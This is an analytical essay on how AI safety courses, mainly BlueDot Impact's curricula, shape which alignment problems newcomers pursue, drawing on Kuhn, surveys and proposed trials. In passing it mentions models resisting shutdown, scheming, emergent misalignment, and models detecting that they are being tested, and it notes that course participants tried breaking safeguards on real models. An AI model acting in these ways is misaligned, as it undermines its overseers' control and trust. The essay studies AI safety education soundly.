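BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* included two weeks on scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. One approach is to break up the task. People may not have time to check a summary of a whole novel, but they can check summaries of short passages, then summaries of those summaries, and so on up to the full book. Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Its inventors hoped a judge would spot false claims more easily with an opponent there to point them out. The two weeks on oversight took three and a quarter hours of reading, according to BlueDot Impact's *Agent foundations* (2023), which lists the time needed for most units of that year's course.

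In early 2023, discussion groups studied governance in week seven unless they chose agent foundations instead. Reynolds (2023) recalled in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that the group he facilitated chose agent foundations, although he would have preferred governance. Groups that chose agent foundations got more than three times as much reading on it as everyone had in 2022, but the other groups got none.

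BlueDot Impact rebuilt the course for March 2024. Its *Template Session Plan* (2024) has two sessions on the future of AI and the case for AI safety, followed by one each on learning from human feedback, scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability, technical approaches to governance, and how to contribute. The plan has no session on agent foundations.

| Version | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
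|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Half of week six | Half of week six |
| 2022 | All of week six, with 95 minutes of core reading | Part of week seven, with 25 to 30 minutes |
| Early 2023 | All of week six, with about 100 minutes | An alternative to governance in week seven, with about 100 minutes |
| March 2024 | One session of seven | None |
| 2026 | One unit of six | None |

### Why agent foundations disappeared

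In December 2024, BlueDot Impact published a list of subjects missing from that autumn's course and said that eight part-time weeks could not cover everything. But lack of space can't be the whole reason. The March 2024 course had seven sessions, while most BlueDot courses had eight. When BlueDot Impact (2024) added an eighth in June, it used the session for three other subjects. These were robustness to attack, unlearning (making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge) and AI control, which aims to stop a model doing damage even if it has the wrong goals. BlueDot said that participants had asked about the first two and that both were important for preventing catastrophe.

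Difficulty doesn't explain the removal either. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024), the specialist who ran the course, reported that participants complained more about the mechanistic interpretability session than about any other, because several found the readings very hard. They also gave it the highest ratings, and BlueDot kept it.

One person who was considering starting a separate course on conceptual alignment research still publicly called the removal reasonable. He argued that slow theoretical work is less pressing if powerful AI is only a few years away. He also doubted that most beginners would get much from a week on the subject, and thought a session that left much of the group wondering why they had to learn it would be a bad experience. He added that progress in conceptual research was "less of a numbers game", so it made sense to look for a few people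 who had already been reading about alignment for months or years.

Another participant in these discussions objected that BlueDot's course seemed designed to send people into experimental work at AI companies. He noted that three of the five items in its short introduction to why alignment is difficult were about training models on human or AI feedback. He added that people recommended the course to nearly everyone and that there was no well-known alternative. A facilitator on the June 2024 course also worried that the techniques it taught did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment.

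The argument from short timelines is weaker than it looks because it assumes that experiments on current models will be enough. People at MIRI doubt this. They find the lack of a theory more alarming if superintelligence might be only a few years away, though that doesn't make a theory easier to find. BlueDot itself wrote in its list of omissions that it was unclear whether future AI systems would use technology similar to today's.

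The argument about beginners is better, because few people could do anything useful in agent foundations after a week, and a dedicated course would serve them better than a rushed session. Ngo included the subject as one of three optional tracks in Alignment 201, a more advanced curriculum that he intended mainly for independent study. But the half hour in 2022 was meant only to let a few people with the right interests discover that the subject existed, which takes little course time. An optional reading list is a poor substitute. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that optional items rarely had more than 20 readers, apart from those that exercises referred to or that used to be compulsory.

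BlueDot's list of omissions also included two subjects that would have been near the centre of the field earlier in its history. One was inverse reinforcement learning, which Ngo had taught in 2021 along with a cooperative version that Russell's proposal for AI depends on. The other was what BlueDot tentatively called technical moral philosophy, the search for good goals to give an advanced AI system. In March 2024, participants had at least voted on whether "we must 'solve' moral philosophy" to align AI with human values. Someone who learned about alignment from this course would know much more about training a model towards a goal than about choosing the goal.

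BlueDot's course now taught fewer theories of what an agent is, but it had broadened to include more ways to prevent a disaster, whatever its cause. AI control, for example, falls outside Christiano's definition of alignment, and unlearning can help against criminals who misuse an obedient model.

### What the course says about AI ethics

In its 2024 description for applicants, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, BlueDot warned that the course was not for people who wanted one "that covers all possible AI risks and ethical concerns". The course focused on catastrophic risks from future AI systems, though many of the methods could help with other problems. BlueDot gave the same warning to applicants for the five-day version, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, until its last round in February 2025.

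In practice, this defines alignment as separate from fairness, even if BlueDot never said so. BlueDot told people what they would not get and let them look elsewhere. The remark about methods is also one of the usual arguments for merging the two fields. But to interest people in bias, a course needs to show them a biased system and a way to study it, not just teach a transferable skill. BlueDot's 2024 session titles don't mention such a system.

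Some participants didn't separate AI safety from AI ethics. In its announcement of the June round, BlueDot quoted a graduate of the March 2024 course who wanted a career in "AI safety/ethics" and was about to start a master's degree in AI ethics. She said the course had introduced her to lines of research she could pursue during the degree.

The descriptions of BlueDot's 2026 courses no longer include the warning about ethical concerns, so newcomers now have to notice the omission themselves. The subject doesn't appear to have changed, since the courses are still about the dangers of advanced AI.

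### From one alignment course to AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model whose coding and mathematics scores surprised even experts. BlueDot decided that its courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming. It interviewed more than 50 people working on AI safety and found that they disagreed about strategy. Those most worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control of AI training, while those most worried about concentrated power leaned towards spreading AI development widely and making society more resilient.

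BlueDot responded by teaching a framework that could accommodate all of them. BlueDot Impact (2025) compared AI safety with a nuclear reactor that has several independent safeguards, so that no single failure is a disaster. It described five layers of defence:

- preventing the training of dangerous models;
- detecting dangerous abilities before they cause harm;
- constraining models that have those abilities;
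- making society able to withstand attacks;
- adapting the economy and government to AGI.

BlueDot places alignment research in the third of its five layers and interpretability in the second, whereas Ji and colleagues treat interpretability as one of the aims of alignment. Alignment had been the name of the whole course, but it became one kind of work within a single layer. BlueDot also called for "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers", including economists, treaty negotiators and cybersecurity specialists.

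BlueDot Impact planned separate courses on AGI strategy, governance, defensive engineering and technical safety. Most people now start with *AGI Strategy*. It takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks, and promises participants a view on which problems matter most and whether they should go into technical research, governance, biosecurity or something new. BlueDot advertises it with warnings about powerful AI from the heads of Anthropic and Google, the president of the European Commission and a White House adviser, but none of the warnings is about a person whom an AI system has already harmed.

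BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a 30-hour course for researchers, engineers and students who want to make AI "aligned, controlled and hard to misuse". Its main topics are alignment through human feedback, mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight. After the June 2024 course, Jones considered dropping AI control because little else in the syllabus built on it and there were few good readings, but two years later it was one of the main topics. A syllabus reflects what its designers thought important in a particular year, so people who took the course two years apart may have learned rather different versions of the field.

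BlueDot counted more than 2,000 alumni of its AI Safety Fundamentals courses in 2024 and about 5,000 people trained in technical safety, AI policy and biosecurity by mid-2025. In late 2026 it gave two totals, "10,000+" and 12,000. These figures combine courses of very different lengths and subjects, so we can't tell from them how many people have studied alignment for eight weeks. BlueDot's claims about careers are even harder to interpret. In 2025 it said that around 1,000 graduates worked in high-impact jobs, but in 2026 it said that "100s" were working on making AI go well. Some of the difference may come from what it counted.

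Local groups also run the curriculum without BlueDot's teachers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) recommended Ngo's version to group organisers, along with an edition for people who preferred to do all the reading during a two-hour meeting. In 2026, BlueDot Impact supplied a sample advertisement for student societies that wanted to run their own AGI Strategy course. These local versions have the same omissions, and they may be the only ones that many people can join, because BlueDot rejects most applicants to some of its courses (it accepted 28% for the alignment course as of March 2025).

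### Other courses and a textbook

BlueDot's choices are easier to judge beside other introductions. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), which has the same name as BlueDot's old programme and a similar structure. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, designed a university course for students who could already run experiments on models, and listed the questions it might cover in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* and runs the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* based on it.

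| Introduction | Length | Topics | Space for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety, 2026 | 30 hours in six units | Training safer models, evaluations, interpretability, control, how to contribute | Mostly in the unit on training |
| MIT AI Alignment, 2026 | Eight weekly meetings, plus machine learning at one's own pace | AI trends, outer and inner alignment, threats, control and oversight, interpretability and evaluations, governance, careers | Two meetings of eight use the word in their titles |
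| Barak, autumn 2025 | One university term | 19 possible questions, including evaluations, attacks on models, scheming, warfare and surveillance | One question asks what the goal of alignment should be |
| Center for AI Safety textbook and course | Eight weeks of study and a four-week project | Catastrophic risks, how AI works, the safety of single systems, and wider social problems | One section of the third chapter, beside monitoring, robustness and systemic safety |

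These four introductions use "alignment" to mean a part of AI safety, but they disagree about how large a part. The MIT group uses it to cover both faulty rewards and models that pretend to share their developers' goals. The textbook treats it as one topic in a chapter about single AI systems, and its opening chapter gives malicious use, AI races and careless organisations as much prominence as rogue AI. Barak's course is the only one of the four to advertise that the definition is disputed. He planned to ask students whether an aligned AI system should follow instructions, have good values or do something else.

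The outlines of the MIT and Harvard courses also leave out agent foundations, so BlueDot's decision probably reflects a wider shift towards experiments on language models, similar to the shift in the guests on AXRP. A newcomer who avoided BlueDot would not necessarily have found agent foundations elsewhere.

Fairness doesn't appear in the MIT group's topics or Barak's questions either. Barak comes closest to the concerns of AI ethics with questions about mass surveillance, individual freedom and privacy. The Center for AI Safety's book does discuss fairness, in a later chapter on machine ethics that follows a long discussion of catastrophe, whereas Christian's *The Alignment Problem* starts with bias. Two introductions that both cover fairness can therefore leave readers with different ideas of whether it is a central example or an extra.

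Course details change quickly. Between spring and summer 2026, MIT AI Alignment added evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested) to its meeting on interpretability and evaluations. Most of the other headings stayed the same. The group assigns no work between meetings, so anything that doesn't fit into the weekly session is effectively optional.

### Exercises, projects and what comes next

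Two courses that define AI alignment the same way can still lead people to different work, because participants remember what they did as well as what they read. In 2022, Ngo asked participants to play OpenAI's online debate game, in which two people argue and a third judges. By March 2024, BlueDot had participants try to break the safeguards on real AI models and browse the output of sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into many features. One feature might respond mainly to text about a certain city, and a participant could look at examples and guess what it represented. Jones reported that most people found these activities engaging.

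Newcomers could try interpretability without installing anything or understanding the mathematics. Agent foundations had no comparable tool. For a project in that area, Ngo suggested a set of mathematical exercises on topology and related subjects, which can teach a great deal but are unlikely to engage a small group of strangers on a video call. Available software therefore gives some agendas an advantage unrelated to how much they would reduce risk.

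Time limits have a similar effect. Ngo expected people to spend at least 10 hours on their final project, and suggested summarising a paper, training a small network or looking for surprising behaviour in a language model such as GPT-3. In 2024 participants had about 20 hours, which several found too short for anything substantial. Twenty hours is enough to run a simple test on an existing model and chart the results, but hardly enough to interview a useful number of rejected loan applicants or make progress on a theory of rational agents. BlueDot Impact now offers the project as a separate 25-hour sprint, and expects applicants to be comfortable with coding.

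The share of participants who submitted one of these projects rose from 17% in early 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024. BlueDot helped by keeping discussion groups together and providing templates and examples of good work. It also hired judges to score the projects, comment on them and nominate some for prizes. A beginner who looks through the winning projects for ideas learns what the organisers consider a good problem.

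BlueDot has deliberately used projects this way. Jones wrote that participants commonly failed to grasp the importance of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood "which parts of AI safety we think people should be motivated to work on". The organisers had tried to correct this by shaping the projects, but he didn't think they had done enough. His account is unusually direct evidence that a course's designers want to influence which problems people choose, and in it he admits that participants don't simply absorb the designers' priorities. He was more satisfied with what participants knew, and most of those he interviewed could describe the main techniques.

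To apply for Barak's course, students had to reproduce a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Barak offered to refund up to $40 of computing costs. Everyone who got in had already done a small piece of experimental alignment research. The task also kept out anyone who was interested in the philosophy of AI but couldn't fine-tune a model.

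The people who teach a course can make a research agenda seem more attainable. The governance course that ran alongside Ngo's, announced in *AI Governance Course*, included sessions with speakers. BlueDot now promises that an AI safety expert will lead every discussion and connect the readings to work at real organisations. The former participant it quotes on its technical course page is Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, so the quote promotes interpretability as well as the course.

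What happens after the last session probably has the strongest influence on what newcomers work on. BlueDot says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". It looks for promising participants while they are still studying, introduces them to employers and gives some of them small grants to start projects. The technical course is meant to make people strong candidates for fellowships, which are temporary research programmes with mentors. BlueDot names eight, including MATS and Anthropic Fellows, and offers to help people decide which to apply for. One graduate, in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, credited the interpretability unit with changing what he was working on. Someone in his position would have had several places to apply, while a participant who finished the same course and wanted to audit hiring software would have to find the next step alone.

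## What it would mean for an introduction to steer its readers

An introduction steers a reader when it causes them to work on a different problem than they would have chosen without it. The graduate who credited BlueDot's interpretability unit with changing his work may well be right, but he can't know what he would have done otherwise. He might have heard about interpretability on a podcast a month later, or seen a job advertisement.

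### Steering, recruiting, informing and attracting

If "without it" means taking no course at all, some participants would never have entered the field, and the comparison mixes up joining the field with choosing a problem within it. Comparing two introductions avoids this. Suppose a student could take course A, which spends two weeks on mechanistic interpretability, or course B, which spends those weeks on agent foundations. Let *Y*(A) and *Y*(B) be the problems she would be working on two years after each course. Course A steers her, relative to course B, if she would be doing alignment research either way but *Y*(A) and *Y*(B) are different problems.

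Nobody can observe both, since she only takes one course first. With a large enough group, though, researchers can estimate an average:

steering towards interpretability = share working on it after A − share of the same people who would be working on it after B.

Opposite effects can cancel out in this average. If course A draws ten people into interpretability and puts off ten others who find the readings too hard, the average is zero, even though the course has changed twenty careers.

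An introduction recruits people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, such as a web developer who reads Yudkowsky and Soares and retrains. It informs people who learn what a sparse autoencoder is and then return to the problem they were already working on. It attracts people who were already persuaded, such as a programmer who has decided to work on interpretability and picks a course because it covers the subject. She would have done the same work if the course had been full. BlueDot's totals of graduates with jobs in the field don't separate these people from anyone its courses steered.

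Informing and steering can overlap. A course may steer a participant by teaching her a fact that changes her mind about what to work on, and most people would call that education.

### Four premises

The claim that introductions steer newcomers depends on four premises:

1. Newcomers meet the field through a small number of introductions.
2. These introductions differ in how they define alignment and what they emphasise.
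3. Readers, listeners and participants carry the difference into their choice of problem.
4. The effect remains after allowing for prior interests, mentors, jobs and funding.

To establish that newcomers rely on a few introductions, researchers would have to ask recent entrants which ones they used and in what order. The order matters because someone who reads Christian, takes BlueDot's course and then listens to AXRP has seen three different descriptions of the field, and the differences may partly cancel out. Researchers would also need to find people who gave up, because a survey of working researchers misses anyone who left because of a bad introduction.

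Tables of contents already give good evidence that introductions differ, but steering is harder to detect where introductions agree. If the BlueDot, MIT and Harvard courses all turn people away from agent foundations by leaving it out, their graduates will look alike, and researchers who compare them will find no steering. Researchers would need to compare these graduates with people who started elsewhere. BlueDot's early 2023 groups could study agent foundations, but those groups chose it themselves, so prior interest could explain any difference.

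To test the premise about problem choice, researchers need records of the same people before and after an introduction. Preferably, these records would show what people worked on, not just what they said excited them. A participant who says in an exit survey that she is keen on AI control may spend the next three years on something else because that was the job she got.

Funding is one rival cause. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the interpretability field, notes that effective altruist charities have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. It adds that if the alignment community lost faith in it, some of that money could disappear and many of the researchers might leave. A course that taught interpretability while grants were plentiful would have many graduates working in interpretability, even if nobody had paid attention to the readings. Mentors and job openings could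 produce the same pattern.

Adjusting for these causes is difficult because some of them may be effects of the introduction. Suppose a course persuades a student to try interpretability, and she then finds a mentor in the subject who gets her a job. Comparing her only with people who had similar mentors would hide most of the course's effect. Researchers should adjust for the contacts and interests people had before the course, and treat later ones as possible ways the course steered them.

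### Kuhn on learning a field's problems

The best-known account of how teaching might have this effect is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn called research "normal science" when it builds on a past achievement that a community accepts as its foundation. Textbooks now present these achievements to students. Before textbooks became popular in the early nineteenth century, classics such as Newton's *Opticks* did the same job, which was to "define the legitimate problems and methods of a research field". They could do this because the work in them was impressive enough to draw a lasting group of people away from rival approaches and left that group plenty of problems to solve. Kuhn called such an achievement a paradigm.

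Students learn a paradigm largely by practising on examples. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought that scientists use a solved problem as a template for related ones, and that textbook exercises train students to do this. An astronomer who has modelled a planet's orbit still needs some ingenuity to model a comet's, but knows what kind of answer to look for.

The CoinRun experiment could play this role in alignment. A student who moves the coin herself learns a method for studying goal misgeneralisation: train a system under one set of conditions, change one thing, and see which goal it pursues. She can then look for the equivalent of the coin in a language model. The exercise doesn't teach her a comparable method for deciding whether a court should use risk scores, so that question may not look like research to her.

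Patton argues in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice* that this initiation is central to Kuhn's explanation of why paradigms can be incommensurable, meaning roughly that they lack a common standard for comparison. People who learned alignment through the example of a biased risk score and people who learned it through the example of an agent that resists shutdown may have a mild version of this problem.

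But Kuhn was mainly describing mature sciences, where he thought the answers students are taught take a deep hold because the education is "both rigorous and rigid". A physics degree takes years, and a student can't practise physics without something like one. BlueDot's technical course, by contrast, takes 30 hours and is optional. Critics of Kuhn's theory of textbooks have focused on how widely it applies, according to Wang Guangchao's *A Research on Kuhn's Theory of Science Textbooks*.

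Alignment seems closer to Kuhn's description of young sciences. He wrote that most sciences begin with several competing schools, each with a reasonable claim to be scientific. A newcomer may reach any of several defensible conclusions, and Kuhn thought that their experience in other fields, accidents in their investigation and their own makeup probably decide which. If so, a former philosopher would drift towards agent foundations and a former programmer towards interpretability, whatever they read first. Kuhn therefore offers a plausible way for introductions to steer people, but also a reason to expect a weaker effect in a field as unsettled as alignment.

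### How a community keeps a shared outlook

A community can teach its members which problems matter without a standard textbook. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton describe how this happens in AI safety. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

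The paper examines four places where this happens. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists them as web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These could plausibly reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is a few years away could make slow theoretical work look less useful, and a careers adviser might then recommend faster work. People who enter a prize competition also work on a question that the organisers chose. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that researchers post work on the forums without peer review and others quickly build on it. She also described a "canon" that newcomers read, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism. Many of these readers had studied computer science,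 mathematics, statistics or physics.

This gives some support to the premise that people meet the field through few introductions. It also suggests that a book or course is rarely the only influence on a newcomer. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence* there, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. She was worried about the ethics of technology and looking for like-minded people before she opened the book, so even in this story it is unclear how much the book influenced her.

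Ahmed and her colleagues described what the AI safety community does, starting in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving it large sums through the FTX Future Fund. In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed explained that she wanted to know how people came to the community from outside and what would happen when a small, close-knit group suddenly received so much money. This descriptive method is well suited to finding out how the community's parts fit together, but it can't be used to measure how many people changed research problems because of any one part. The paper also leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics, which may have its own canon, funders and prizes. Without that comparison, we don't know whether the AI safety community teaches its outlook unusually effectively or does what most research communities do.

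The paper appeared in a special issue on power in AI, and the issue's editors told Hendrix that several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher. The contributors reviewed one another's work. One editor called this a supportive form of peer review and said that earlier reviewers had discouraged criticism of the computing community. He may be right about those reviewers, but contributors who share a critical theme are also unlikely to press one another hard to consider other explanations.

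Ahmed's own observations suggest that the outlook is less uniform than the phrase "epistemic community" implies. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used FTX money to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Other people wore effective altruism merchandise but told her they liked the community and didn't agree with all its ideas. A later sociological study, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), describes AI safety as a space between fields, in which researchers with mixed credentials connect universities and companies. Someone can work in that space for years because of a grant or a job without accepting the worldview behind it.

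### A gap that was there beforehand

Suppose researchers ask people which agenda they would most like to work on, before and after a course. They put the same question to a comparison group of people who are interested in AI safety but didn't take the course. The share who prefer interpretability might look like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course-takers | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
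| Comparison group | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Difference | 20 points | 25 points | 5 points |

The course's estimated effect is 5 points. Both groups moved towards interpretability, perhaps because of an exciting new result, and the course-takers moved 5 points further. Economists call this calculation difference in differences. In the "after" column, course-takers are twice as likely to prefer interpretability, a gap of 25 points, but 20 of those points were there before the course began.

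The estimate assumes that the share among course-takers would also have risen by 5 points without the course. This is doubtful because people who apply for a course may already be reading more each week, so their interests could be changing faster than other people's.

Even the arithmetic is open to question. The comparison group's share grew by a quarter, from 20% to 25%. If the course-takers' share would also have grown by a quarter without the course, it would have gone from 40% to 50% anyway, and the course had no effect. Another common method compares odds, the number of people who prefer interpretability divided by the number who don't. The comparison group's odds rose by a third. The same rise among course-takers would have taken their share to about 47%, so the course would account for the remaining 3 points. We can therefore get an effect of 5, 3 or 0 points from the same four percentages,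 depending on how we think interest spreads.

Economics offers a real case of this kind. Economics students tend to be more selfish and conservative than other students, and many people have blamed the teaching. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi 2024) describes a study of 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Some were taking intermediate microeconomics, where the models usually assume that people care only about themselves, and others were taking nutrition. At the beginning and end of the semester, they played games for real money that measured their generosity and answered questions about policy. The economics students started out slightly less generous, slightly further right and much fonder of markets. Over the semester, the two groups changed by similar amounts, with a possible exception on immigration policy, so most of the difference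 between them was there before the courses began.

*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) compared students in four microeconomics courses and found no discernible effect on self-interest, whatever the course content. This suggests that a course's syllabus is an unreliable guide to its influence. The courses also lasted a semester, much longer than most introductions to alignment.

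Before-and-after surveys leave another problem unsolved, which Ifcher and Zarghamee raise in their work on economics teaching. Even if a course changes people, the cause may be their classmates or teachers, and comparing whole courses can't identify which part of the content was responsible. If BlueDot's participants moved towards interpretability, the reason might have been the readings, a charming facilitator or the ambitions of the other people on the call.

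### Testing two syllabuses

A better test would take people already accepted onto a course and randomly assign their discussion groups to one of two syllabuses. One might spend two weeks on interpretability, and the other one week on interpretability and one on agent foundations. Everything else should be the same, including the hours, the careers advice and the mix of facilitators.

Before assigning people to syllabuses, the organisers would ask everyone what they wanted to work on. They would then record which final project each person chose and, a year or two later, what each person was working on. Someone who didn't know which syllabus each person had followed should classify the work. The analysis should include people who dropped out, because otherwise a syllabus that drove away people who dislike programming would appear to have made its students more interested in it.

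Random assignment would make the groups similar on average in prior interests, contacts and ambition, and in traits nobody measured. The organisers would not need to assume that two self-selected groups would have changed at the same rate.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 50%, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, such a trial would need about 1,560 people per syllabus. Members of a discussion group also influence each other, so six people in one group provide less information than six strangers. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within groups of six, the required number rises by half, to about 2,300 per syllabus. With the same correlation, detecting a difference between 35% and 50% would take only about 250 per syllabus. One round the size of BlueDot's in 2021, with 150 participants, couldn't reliably detect either difference, but several larger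 rounds together could detect the bigger one.

The result would hold only for people who apply for such courses and for the two syllabuses tested. It wouldn't show how a popular book affects a casual reader. An oversubscribed course could also run a lottery for its last places, but comparing the course with no course would again mix recruitment with steering.

Experiments in other subjects suggest that the idea is plausible. The closest is *Timing Matters* (Patterson, Pope and Feudo, 2023), which studied students at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The academy randomly assigns students to take certain required courses either during the semester in which they choose a major or afterwards. Students who took a course in the deciding semester were 109% more likely to choose the matching major, according to *Timing Is Everything*, a conference version of the study. That is an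 increase of only 2.6 percentage points, because few students choose any particular major. About half the effect lasted until graduation, even though switching majors later was easy.

All these students had to take the course at some point, so the difference came from when they took it. For alignment, this suggests that a week on interpretability could influence newcomers more if it comes just before fellowship applications are due. It also makes the null result from economics weaker evidence against steering, since it may be much easier to change which subject people choose than to change their moral outlook.

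Teaching can sometimes change behaviour too. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* follows up an experiment in which philosophers assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read one article, could watch a video and joined a 50-minute discussion. The philosophers then checked campus food receipts. Among students who had studied meat ethics, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the other group it stayed at 52%. The follow-up extended the work to another 730 students. Changing lunch is far easier than changing career, but studies of alignment courses need evidence like these receipts, which record what people did.

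### When steering does harm

Steering readers isn't necessarily a fault in an introduction. A good teacher should be able to talk a student out of a hopeless project. Whether steering harms a field depends partly on how many people already work on each agenda.

Suppose the value of an agenda grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, because the early workers take the most promising problems. Going from 1 person to 4 then doubles the value, and doubling it again takes a total of 16. If agenda *i* has *n*ᵢ workers and quality *q*ᵢ, the field's total value is the sum of *q*ᵢ√*n*ᵢ. The table shows the results for 100 people and two agendas.

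| Workers on first and second agenda | Equal quality | First worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 80 and 20 | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| 90 and 10 | 12.6 | 22.1 |
| 20 and 80 | 13.4 | 17.9 |

When the agendas are equally good, an even split is best, and a 90/10 split loses about a tenth of the possible value. When the first agenda is twice as good, the best split is 80/20, because under this rule the number of workers on each agenda should be proportional to the square of its quality. Steering people towards the better agenda then helps, and a course that gave both equal time could make the field worse.

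Organisers cannot easily tell which agenda is better. If they put 80 people on the wrong one, the total falls to 17.9, so they have more to lose than to gain by leaving an even split. They would need to be about 74% sure of their choice for an 80/20 split to do better on average than an even one. At 75%, the best split would be about 66 to 34. Few people who have watched the field's popular agendas change since 2014 could claim to be much surer than that.

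The loss from steering people also depends on how they are already divided between agendas. If two equally good agendas start with an even split, moving 5 people from one to the other causes a loss of only 0.02. If the split is 90/10 and 5 of the 10 people on the smaller agenda move to the larger one, the loss is 0.67, more than thirty times as much. A course's small effect may therefore be harmless for popular agendas but serious for one like agent foundations, if that work is worth doing at all.

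These numbers depend heavily on the square root. Some research needs a critical mass, because building the tools, checking the results and training successors is too much work for one person. If value grew with the square of the number of workers, 100 people on one agenda would produce twice as much as two groups of 50. The model also treats people as interchangeable, but pushing a gifted mathematician into running experiments on language models would waste her talent even if the field's overall split looked ideal.

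Steering can also wrong the people being steered. If an organiser lets participants believe that a syllabus covers the whole field when it covers only the part that funders like, those who choose what to work on based on that belief haven't really had a choice. BlueDot's old warning that its course didn't cover all ethical concerns was a modest protection against this.

### Shared frameworks and independent views

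People who want newcomers to learn a common framework can appeal to Kuhn. He thought effective research scarcely begins until a community believes it has firm answers about what exists in its subject and which questions are legitimate. Researchers who share those answers don't have to reargue the foundations in every paper and can pursue details that would otherwise seem too narrow. The struggling Cambridge reading group lacked a shared starting point of this kind.

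Newcomers may not need their own theory of the field, either. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post, mostly argues for more careful reasoning, but it concedes that people can perhaps do useful work without their own detailed view of why AI safety matters. For example, an engineer who builds a good tool for inspecting neural networks has helped even if she took the case for building it on trust.

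But the same post warns about newcomers who accept the conclusions while confused by the arguments. If the engineer's project stops making sense because models have changed, she won't know what to do instead. One experienced field-builder has also used Kuhn to argue against the standard approach. He argues that sending people down a known path makes sense in an established science, but nobody knows where alignment research will lead, so courses and fellowships that send everyone the same way multiply any mistake the organisers make.

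He supports this with a theorem by the social scientist Scott Page. If several people estimate a number, the squared error of their average guess equals their average squared error minus the variance of their guesses:

error of the average = average error − diversity.

Suppose the right answer is 16 and two people guess 10 and 20. Their squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26. Each guess is 5 away from their mean of 15, so the diversity is 25, and the squared error of the mean is only 1. If both had guessed 11, their average squared error would be slightly lower, at 25, but their mean would be off by 5 instead of 1.

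The theorem applies to estimates that someone averages, such as forecasts. Nobody averages research agendas, and combining ten bad theories of agency doesn't produce a good one. But people who learned from different sources are still less likely to share a blind spot, provided that they check each other's work.

Alignment research may not get much independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent replications, outside audits or external attempts to break the central claim in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, and found none. The sample is tiny and was coded by one person, but it suggests that independent verification isn't routine. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world outside universities and escaped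 academia's baggage, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Kuhn wasn't very worried about shared mistakes. He thought normal science often suppresses new ideas, but not for very long, because eventually the best people in the field fail to solve a problem or a piece of equipment behaves unexpectedly. This is reassuring only if people can survive the surprise, and Navaie points out that nobody can ethically test a system to failure when the failure might be a catastrophe. Researchers who expect plenty of small warnings first can see a common framework as an efficient way to get started, which experiments will correct. Those who fear that the first clear sign of a mistake could be the disaster itself have much more reason to want some newcomers to start with a different introduction.

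## What surveys show about how newcomers enter the field

Surveys offer a fair amount of evidence about how people first come across AI safety, but very little about how they choose a problem once they have joined. Much of the evidence comes from the effective altruism movement, which supplied many safety researchers. The respondents therefore include people who went on to work on pandemics or global poverty, and were often introduced to the movement rather than to alignment.

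### Where people first heard of it

The latest large survey seems to be the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, since a reader of Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* asked why there was none in 2025. The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran the 2024 survey and recruited respondents through direct emails, websites and blogs.

Respondents picked the one source from which they had first heard of effective altruism. The most common was personal contacts (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and books, articles and blog posts (12.7%). Among the 111 people who said it was a book, the most common answer was William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, followed by Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*. Both are mainly about helping people effectively. Someone who came to alignment through effective altruism may have picked up that community's views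 about what matters before reading any definition of alignment.

Respondents also ticked every factor that had been important in getting them involved. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% ticked 80,000 Hours, more than any other factor. But almost a fifth of respondents had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, and without them the figure was 53%. Those who ticked at least one factor ticked 3.7 on average. This gives some support to the premise that newcomers meet the field through a small number of introductions, but most people have had several, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate.

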